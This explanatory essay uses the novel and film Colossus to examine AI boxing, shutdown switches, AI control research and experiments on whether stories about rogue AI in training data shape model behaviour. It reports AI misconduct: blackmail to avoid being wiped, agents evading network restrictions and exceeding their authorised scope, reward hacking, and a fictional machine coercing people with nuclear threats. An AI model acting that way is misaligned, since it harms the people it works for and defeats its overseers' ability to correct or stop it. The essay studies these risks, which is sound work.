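In the novel, the United States and Canada have merged by the 1990s and spent ten years building a computer to run their nuclear defences. Charles Forbin, who led the project, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is eager to give up the responsibility. In the film, Forbin is more confident. He switches on Colossus himself and tells the public that it is not capable of creative thought. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's President announcing that since eight o'clock that morning, the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine". He adds that the machine feels no fear, hate or envy, and that it cannot act unless there is a threat.

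Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, and in the film the Americans hope to learn what Guardian can do. The two computers begin with elementary arithmetic and quickly pass beyond any mathematics people know. The governments cut the link because they fear the machines are trading military secrets. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands die anyway. In the film, the governments blame the deaths on a failed missile test and a meteorite.

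From then on, people mostly do as the machines tell them. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer on the machines' orders. Colossus monitors Forbin everywhere with cameras and microphones, so he persuades it that he needs private time with a mistress. His colleague Cleo Markham plays the part and carries messages to the others. They cannot reach the computer, so they try to disarm its missiles during routine maintenance. In the film, some programmers also feed Colossus a test program meant to overload it, and it has them executed.

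Colossus notices the sabotage of the missiles too. In the film it waits, then detonates two warheads and kills thousands of people as a lesson. In the novel it fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. It orders people to clear an island of its inhabitants (the Isle of Wight in the novel, Crete in the film) and build it a larger successor there. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it. He answers "Never!" at the end of the film and a less certain "Never?" at the end of the novel.

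Colossus depends on people for almost everything except launching missiles. They build its voice, install its cameras and carry out its executions, and they obey because it can destroy their cities. In his humorous column *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), the computer scientist David Pynadath points out that a machine with the world's nuclear arsenal could manage with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." Vinge's prisoner and Ava in *Ex Machina* need great intelligence because they start with no power over anyone. Colossus has its missiles from the start, so a much less intelligent machine in its place might have done nearly as well.

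### Handing over authority before testing

In the novel, the President argues for the handover by quoting the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that one may reasonably expect a man to walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent over ten years and 87 per cent over two hundred. A government that accepted these figures would have good reason to change something.

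But the machine could also fail catastrophically, and nobody in the story has estimated how likely that is. Suppose the government had kept human officers in charge for ten more years while it tested Colossus, accepting a 10 per cent risk of war in the meantime. If war and a catastrophic fault in the machine are equally bad, the delay is worthwhile when testing lowers the chance of such a fault by more than ten percentage points. That seems a modest reduction to expect from testing a new machine that controls every missile in the country.

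In his SFFWorld review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, Mark Yon complains that the characters are too trusting and writes that people today would expect years of testing and numerous safeguards. The novel explains that these would make Colossus vulnerable, which Yon finds plausible but "not great". This explains the lack of an off switch better than the lack of tests, because the government could have finished testing before it sealed the mountain. It could also have let Colossus advise human officers for some years and compared its advice with their decisions.

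Tests might still have missed the fault. Colossus first surprises its makers by announcing that Guardian exists, and they could hardly have tested how Colossus would respond to a machine they did not know about. The President's assurance that Colossus cannot act without a threat would also have been hard to test, because Colossus itself judges what is a threat. According to *La IA y un libro que anticipó (casi) todo*, a 2026 column in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the two machines conclude that humanity is the main threat to its own survival.

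Critics differ on whether Colossus departs from its assignment. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as developing ambitions of its own, while La Nación's columnist thinks it pursues a legitimate goal by means nobody foresaw. The second reading fits Colossus's claim to the world that its makers built it to prevent war and it has done so. On either reading, Colossus can impose its wishes only because somebody gave it the weapons.

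### A machine nobody can switch off

Pynadath compares Colossus with HAL in *2001*, whose higher functions an astronaut can disconnect by hand. The space programme that built HAL included this safeguard. The military planners behind Colossus worried about Soviet saboteurs, so they made it impossible for anyone to interfere with the machine. Pynadath concludes that a designer of evil machines should seek money from an agency that is "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself".

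The planners had a good reason to make Colossus impossible to switch off. A nuclear deterrent works only if the enemy expects it to survive an attack, and an enemy who could switch Colossus off would do so before launching anything. In the film, Colossus has its own nuclear reactor and is surrounded by a belt of radiation. When Forbin later looks for a way to sabotage it, he remembers that his team spent eleven thousand man-years making it impenetrable.

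The result looks like a box, with thick walls and few ways in, but the walls protect the machine from its owners. They would not confine it either, since it can still send orders to the missiles. Researchers who describe only the strength of a machine's enclosure leave out whom the walls protect and what the machine can command from inside.

The government could have made Colossus's command of the missiles expire each midnight unless the President renewed it. An enemy could then have disarmed the country within a day by killing the President, which is a serious drawback for a deterrent. Colossus could also have threatened to use the missiles before midnight unless the President renewed its authority. But it would have had to make that threat on the first day, before it had made contact with Guardian or learned how people respond to threats.

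### Two machines that agree

The link between Colossus and Guardian is the nearest thing in the story to an escape. Both governments approve it and intend to monitor what passes through, but the machines invent a language that nobody can read. One of the scientists in the film compares the exchange to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. That would be roughly ten million times a student's pace, or ten times the ratio in Vinge's essay. At that speed, nobody could keep up even if the machines used plain English.

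Lampson's rule was that the owner of a confined program should specify in advance what may pass. The governments could have allowed only messages in a fixed format, at a rate their staff could read, though they would have learned less about the other side's machine. They chose an open link because each wanted to know more about its enemy. La Nación's columnist sees the same pressure in 2026 in the rivalry between the United States and China and in competition among technology companies.

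Before the machines are linked, each country's last protection against a fault in the other's machine is its own machine. If Colossus attacks the Soviet Union for no reason, Guardian can shoot the missile down. Once the machines cooperate, Guardian refuses to defend its own country until the humans give in. Drexler hoped that AI systems could control other AI systems, but if the systems find a common interest and cooperate like this, having two from different builders is no safer than having one.

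An online essay about the film, *Colossus*, notes that it reached cinemas only a few months after the first connection on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and reads it as an early expression of anxiety about networked computers. Jones wrote the link into his novel several years before that connection, so he cannot have taken the idea from the ARPANET. The film's audience may have worried about this more than his first readers did.

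Real AI agents have also worked together in ways their developers did not plan, including in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. METR could read those agents' messages afterwards and work out much of what they had been doing, whereas the fictional machines leave nothing for an investigator to read.

### What the box picture leaves out

An AI box makes sense if the machine is dangerous only once it gets out, but Colossus is already dangerous inside. The AI systems that companies sell today don't exactly match either case, because they have some powers but far fewer than Colossus.

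| | AI in a box | Colossus | AI agent connected to software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the barriers | keep the AI from affecting the world | keep people from reaching the machine | limit which tools and data the AI can use |
| How it affects the world | through what it tells the gatekeeper | through missiles and threats | through the accounts and programs it has permission to use |
| When it can first do harm | when someone follows its advice, or it gets out | when the government hands over command | when it receives its first permission |
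| How people can stop it | keep the box shut or cut the power | they cannot | withdraw permissions and stop every copy |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control by whether people can regain control, and its definition does not mention escape. By this standard, people lose control of Colossus when they find that they cannot take the missiles back, even though the machine has not moved.

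### From isolation to connection

Companies released their AI systems first, although most early writers on the subject had expected developers to isolate a powerful AI and discuss its release later. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. In March 2023 it announced plugins, which let the chatbot browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. OpenAI acknowledged that such connections could bring new dangers, such as the system taking harmful or unintended actions. Developers have since built agents that use a computer much as an employee does.

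Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, discussed the reversal in an April 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He recalled that people concerned with safety had long advised developers not to teach an AI to write code and not to connect it to the internet. Stuart Russell had also advised against teaching it about human psychology, in case it learned to manipulate people. By the time of the interview, companies had done all three.

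The early advice concerned machines much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. A developer who connected one of those chatbots to the web was not ignoring Vinge's argument, since the chatbot clearly could not outwit its keepers in three minutes. But the models improved gradually while the connections stayed in place. Companies never had to decide whether to release a confined superhuman machine, only whether to keep offering customers a slightly better version of a product they already used.

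Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for this approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to understand them, adapt and write rules, and that developers learn more from real use than from planning in private. His argument is a fair reply to Jones's novel, in which the government gives the machine control of its whole arsenal in one morning. If Forbin's government had first used the machine to forecast the weather for its air bases, it would have learned something about how the machine interprets instructions before giving it any weapons.

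Gradual release works as a test only if the people doing it are willing to withdraw permissions they have already granted. This becomes harder over time, because each new permission makes the previous ones look normal and customers come to rely on the service. A government can hand over a great deal of authority this way without announcing it in a speech, as the President does.

Customers may not want to go backwards either. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), by Keith Roysdon, describes a shot from the film, only a few seconds long, in which a boy wears a T-shirt with Colossus's logo among a crowd gathered to hear the machine announce its plans for humanity. Roysdon observes that somebody must be making and selling these shirts. Yon doubted in 2015 that the world's powers would accept rule by a machine for the greater good. The boy's T-shirt suggests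 that some people might accept it, although it is evidence only of what the film-makers found believable.

### AI control

People who use connected systems need a way to limit the damage from a bad one. AI control, the research programme that tries to provide this, starts from the assumption that a system may be working against its operators. Without having to settle whether it is, researchers ask how much harm the system could do with the access it has if it tried its hardest, and whether the operators would notice in time. They then look for ways people can still get useful work from it.

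Harm inside the permitted boundary counts as much as harm outside it. Suppose an AI handles 200 bills a day for a company and may approve payments of up to £500 each on its own. A dishonest AI could give away £100,000 a day without breaking into anything or copying itself elsewhere. If auditors check the accounts every five days and can spot every false payment, the company could lose £500,000 between checks. Lowering the limit to £50 cuts the potential loss to a tenth, but people must then approve many more payments by hand.

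A perfect box around the same AI would not change these figures, because making the payments is its job. The figures depend on how much authority the AI has and how long it can misuse that authority unnoticed. Nobody could have controlled Colossus by auditing it, because it had enough authority to cause a catastrophe with one launch, and detecting the misuse afterwards would have been too late. A system with powers like these would have to be trustworthy already, or people would have to keep the final decision themselves.

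*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares AI to an untrusted insider, which suggests that AI control resembles the way organisations deal with their own staff. A bank limits what its cashiers can do alone, keeps records and checks them, all without reading the cashiers' minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes combining several safeguards, none reliable alone, so that one can catch what another misses.

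The comparison fails if the system is much more capable than the people and programs watching it. Operators can guard only against actions they can imagine, and they need to be able to recognise bad work. Forbin's friends are clever and have a good plan, but Colossus watches them carry it out. Researchers in AI control aim at systems that are capable enough to be very useful, and possibly dangerous, but that people can still check. They generally do not claim that their methods would contain a superintelligence.

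Critics answer that methods with this limit offer false comfort. A developer whose safeguards have worked on weaker systems for a year may, partly because of that success, keep giving its systems more authority until the safeguards can no longer contain them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raised a different objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He expects the main danger from the first very powerful systems to be plausible but mistaken research on how to align their successors. Developers could prevent every act of sabotage and still build a disastrous successor by relying on that research.

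Supporters reply that control gives developers more time. Developers could use closely watched systems to speed up alignment research, and catching one trying to sabotage its work would provide evidence that no thought experiment can. That evidence might persuade governments or competitors to slow down. Wentworth's objection is a serious challenge to the research benefit, since extra research is worth having only where people can tell good results from bad. It has less force against the benefit of gathering evidence, because a documented sabotage attempt is useful whether or not the system's research was any good.

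Much depends on how developers use the time that control gives them, and that depends more on companies and governments than on machines. Control does what its supporters hope if developers test a system and solve problems before giving it more authority. If competitive pressure leaves them no time for this work, the critics will have been right even though every safeguard worked as intended.

### The pauses of 2026

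On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his earlier employer, was "acting responsibly". CrimeReads and La Nación both took his resignation as an occasion to revisit *Colossus*. Roysdon adds that some executives of the largest AI companies soon echoed Coxon's caution and called for government oversight and a slower race.

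After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI's second pause went further. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report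 that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

When OpenAI stopped the use of tools, it removed the connections that distinguish an agent from a boxed AI. A company that is worried enough can therefore move back towards isolation, at least for a while and with models that customers do not yet depend on. The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also fits *Colossus* better than it fits most escape stories. A system can exceed its authorised scope without leaving its own computers, by doing more with its permissions than anyone intended.

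Also in September, OpenAI said that safety cases should cover alignment training, confinement and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The developer has to make the argument before the system goes into service. The President in *Colossus* reverses this order by giving the machine command before he announces that it is safe.

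The three parts would have helped to different degrees in the story. Evidence about alignment would have had to show that Colossus understood "prevent war" in a way people could live with. Confinement would have meant keeping it from the launch controls, since the mountain did not confine it. Monitoring would have worked until the machines began to use their own language, and a strict safety case would have required the operators to cut the link at that moment, before either machine had reason to expect it. A safety case is only as reliable as the people who judge it, and a company that judges its own has the same interest in the result as the President did.

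### Why a switch is harder to build than it sounds

OpenAI could stop the training run of 20 September because it was running on computers that the company controlled. People often propose a general shutdown switch for AI as though it were all one machine that could be unplugged. HAL is such a machine. Pynadath notes that Colossus, in the film, is centralised too, but Guardian spreads its work over many parts. Even if the Soviets had got into one of those parts, they might have had much left to do.

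Modern systems are closer to Guardian. A company may run thousands of copies of a model in several data centres, and its agents may start programs on other people's computers. Stopping a copy of the model may not stop a program it has already started. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

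The Xerox researchers stopped their runaway worm with a single message over the network because every segment responded to it. If a similar program were running on 500 computers, and each independently had a 99.5 per cent chance of receiving the order to stop and acting on it, the chance that all of them would stop would be only about 8 per cent. The few left running may not matter if they do nothing without the rest. But the Xerox worm could replace lost segments, and one remaining segment of such a program might be enough to start it again. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 500, each machine's failure rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000.

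Switching a system off also does not undo what it has already done. In the film, the missile Colossus fires at Siberia is in the air for about ten minutes, and cutting the computer's power during that time would not bring it down. An agent that has sent money, deleted files or published a password creates the same problem on a smaller scale, so operators who rely on a switch need to find such actions and reverse them where they can.

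Finally, somebody has to be willing to use the switch, and the authorities in Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" are not. If hospitals and banks depend on an AI system, shutting it down will certainly harm people right away, while the danger of leaving it on may look doubtful. Operators can make the decision easier by keeping older systems ready to take over and practising the changeover while nothing is wrong, though both cost money even in years when nobody needs the switch.

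## Do stories about escape affect the AI systems trained on them?

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including stories about HAL and other rogue machines and essays on why an AI might escape. In the first and longest stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To accurately continue a film script in which a computer finds out that the crew will disconnect it, the model has to predict that the computer will resist. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers as an AI. If this assistant later faces shutdown, it might resist as the computer in the script does.

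Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, written under the pen name TurnTrout (2025). He argued that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals, and called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Nobody disputes that a language model can write a story about an escaping AI, and doing so harms no one. A stronger claim is that a model will take on the role of such an AI when a test or task resembles the story. The strongest claim is that training on such stories makes a model behave worse in general, even in situations that are nothing like fiction.

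### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in invented workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model had the goal of serving American interests and could read and send a company's e-mail. Some models threatened to expose an employee named Kyle after learning that he was having an affair and was about to wipe them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident, or it might have been a side effect of training for other skills. The researchers favour a third explanation, that safety training left a gap and the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. Nearly all of that safety training was ordinary chats in which the model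 had no tools. The researchers suggest that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it most likely learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in such a story.

Anthropic gave a simpler explanation in public. According to Euronews (2026), it wrote on X that the original source of Claude's behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) concluded that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". Both explanations omit the gap in safety training, which is better supported by evidence than the role of the stories.

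In one experiment, researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the scenario called it Claude, and more often when it had a randomly chosen name. Its good conduct therefore seems partly tied to the character Anthropic trained, but the experiment does not show where the bad conduct came from.

They also trained models on new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

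These results show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Misconduct also fell, almost to zero, when the training material was instead three million tokens of chats in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas. To show that science fiction was the cause, the researchers would have had to remove it from a model's pretraining and see whether the blackmail stopped, and they report no such experiment.

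Kutasov and colleagues offer evidence against the other two explanations. When they trained several models further with rewards, the models behaved better, and those that had started with the constitution documents kept their advantage. However, this run used only exercises designed to make models harmless, so it provides little evidence about whether rewards for completing other kinds of task had encouraged the blackmail.

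### Jones Foods and HAL

There is better evidence that a model can pick up a role from its training text. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how, according to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training. The persona came from an earlier Anthropic experiment, and the model probably adopted it because its training data included published transcripts of that experiment. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

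A reader of TurnTrout's essay quotes the same report's observation that the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company the researchers had invented for the experiment. Like the book number in *Ex Machina*, this is good evidence of borrowing, because a model might become deceptive for many reasons but is very unlikely to have made up the same company independently. The source was a scenario that researchers wrote to test an AI, not a novel or film.

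The evidence about HAL is weaker. The essay cites an analysis that estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. A script featuring HAL ranked first, but another reader, Bronson Schoen, pointed out that the second text was about a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake. A model can learn about self-preservation from any story in which somebody tries to stay alive, so removing HAL from the data would not remove the idea.

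### Experiments that change the text

To test whether text about AI affects behaviour in general, researchers have to train several models that differ only in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which made them far smaller than the leading systems. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

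For one model, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, along with unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. For other models, they kept all the ordinary text and added AI-written documents in which an AI behaves badly or well when much is at stake. These made up about 1 per cent of the data and included news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

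The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action would typically help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread. The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 covered questions. After post-training, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

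| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents added only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 42% |
| Bad-AI documents added only in the last 1 per cent or so | 74% | 43% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 9% |
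| Good-AI documents added only in the last 1 per cent or so | 1% | 9% |

Filtering lowered the rate of bad actions on the held-back questions from 40 to 22 per cent. But a model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so a rate of 45 per cent doesn't show a strong inclination towards bad actions. Post-training also reduced the benefit of filtering from 14 percentage points to 6.

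Bad-AI documents spread throughout training raised the rate by only 6 points and made no difference on the held-back questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The same kind of document did much more damage when added near the end of training, and some of that damage remained after post-training.

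The experiment supports the claim that text about AI can affect behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and technical papers along with novels. The researchers came closest to testing fiction with stories about kindly machines. They rewrote public-domain books, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a steadfast AI companion, and made a second set of stories about a virtuous being that went by a special symbol. Neither set helped nearly as much as the documents about high-stakes situations, possibly because stories are mostly plot and scenery, or because the documents were much closer to the test questions.

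Escape fiction might have a weak effect for the same reasons, although a story about a machine resisting shutdown is closer to these questions than one about a friendly companion. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories explained the characters' reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories mattered.

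The numbers also come from single training runs and short multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right answer to a question about shutdown might still act differently when given tools and a long task.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents. In each comment, an assistant judges the preceding text by a written set of values. After identical post-training, models that had seen these comments from the start chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas about AI, while models that had seen them only near the end of pretraining did not improve. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

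The two studies' results on timing may differ because they added different kinds of text. Tice's group used documents about AIs in situations like those in the questions, and a model can perhaps learn from such close examples late in training. The other study used comments on all sorts of text, so a model has to work out what they imply for an AI in a dilemma. Minder and colleagues also trained a model on data with every kind of harmful writing filtered out, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of stories about rogue machines in particular.

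### Other explanations

A model can also learn bad behaviour from the rewards it gets in training. If a task's scoring is flawed, the model may learn to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and others in which reward hacking in realistic training led to broader misbehaviour. A model can learn to misbehave this way without stories about escape, and the July 2026 incident may be an example.

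Both explanations could be partly right. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in current models works through personas, the characters a model has learned to play. But he thinks reward hacking may reflect some motive to get rewards that is not fully part of the assistant's persona.

Fiction and real behaviour might also resemble each other because both follow the same logic. A machine with a task to finish has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, and both a novelist and a computer can work this out. A science-fiction writer made this point in reply to Transformer's article. In the article, Turner says that researchers may find the behaviours that writers predicted because those are the ones they look for.

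Finally, the test itself may be flawed. The blackmail scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and one man in the way of the AI's survival. If a model misbehaves only in scenes like this, the test is better evidence of how the model continues stories than of how it would handle routine work, such as processing a company's invoices.

These explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time.

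| Main cause of the bad behaviour | Remove escape stories from pretraining | Make the test dull but keep the same incentives | Fix the rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role learned from stories | less bad behaviour | less bad behaviour | little change |
| A general effect of the stories | less bad behaviour | little change | little change |
| Rewards | little change | little change | less bad behaviour |
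| Instrumental reasoning about the task | little change | little change | little change |

To test the first column properly, developers would have to remove the fiction and keep the factual writing about AI, which is harder than filtering out both. They would also need to test the changes together, because the causes may interact. Training can reward blackmail only if the model tries it, and stories may make it more likely to try. If a model pretrained on text without rogue machines, and then trained with sound rewards, still resisted shutdown, that would be much stronger evidence for instrumental reasoning than any result so far.

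### What to do with the text

Developers could filter out stories and essays about dangerous AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, this barely affected general ability, lowering the average score on standard tests from 0.49 to 0.48. A more serious drawback is that the model would know less about AI. Raemon, another reader of TurnTrout's essay, wants future systems to help align more powerful ones and doubts that they could do so without knowing how alignment fails. TurnTrout replies that filtering is not meant to keep the model ignorant forever. A model may later find out that people expected AIs to deceive them without itself learning to deceive.

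Filtering also adds little once developers include good examples. After post-training, the model trained on good-AI documents and unfiltered data made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a model trained on the same documents and filtered data. Another weakness of filtering, Evans points out, is that models can infer a whole character from clues that each look harmless.

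A milder option is to keep the stories and label each one according to whether its AI behaves well. Transformer explains that a filter has to catch roughly 90 per cent of the harmful examples to work, while a model trained with labels may learn to recognise unlabelled ones. But somebody has to choose the labels, and viewers of *Ex Machina* would disagree about whether Ava behaves well.

Adding stories and documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data has worked best so far. The forecast *AI 2027* suggests giving an AI a million such stories, and one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an AI fiction publishing house. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples lowered average scores on standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of their documents show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, so the method does not depend on hiding bad behaviour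 from the AI.

This approach can also make a model look safer than it is. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios very similar to their tests, the models passed the tests but did not improve on broader measures of conduct. The good-AI documents also did not prevent a known problem where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general.

Leaving the training data unchanged takes no extra work at first and keeps the model well informed. But developers must then rely on post-training to cover every situation that matters, and Claude 4's post-training did not cover acting as an assistant with access to e-mail.

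None of these options requires people to stop writing about dangerous AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried that critics would use the hypothesis to blame people who warn about the risk. He asked TurnTrout to say clearly that the remedy is to change how developers train AI. TurnTrout added a notice saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would have too little effect to matter among trillions of tokens.

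The numbers support him. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, about one part in four million of a 500-billion-token training set. The bad-AI documents that raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent were as long as about 42,000 such novels. One more novel like *Colossus* would make no measurable difference, but if people had stopped discussing such risks, they might never have thought to test a model for blackmail.

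The Jones Foods case is a reason not to judge the influence of training text by its size alone, since transcripts from a single research project were apparently enough to give a model a role to play. Developers can leave records of their own tests out of the training data without removing any novels, though the model would then know less about those experiments.
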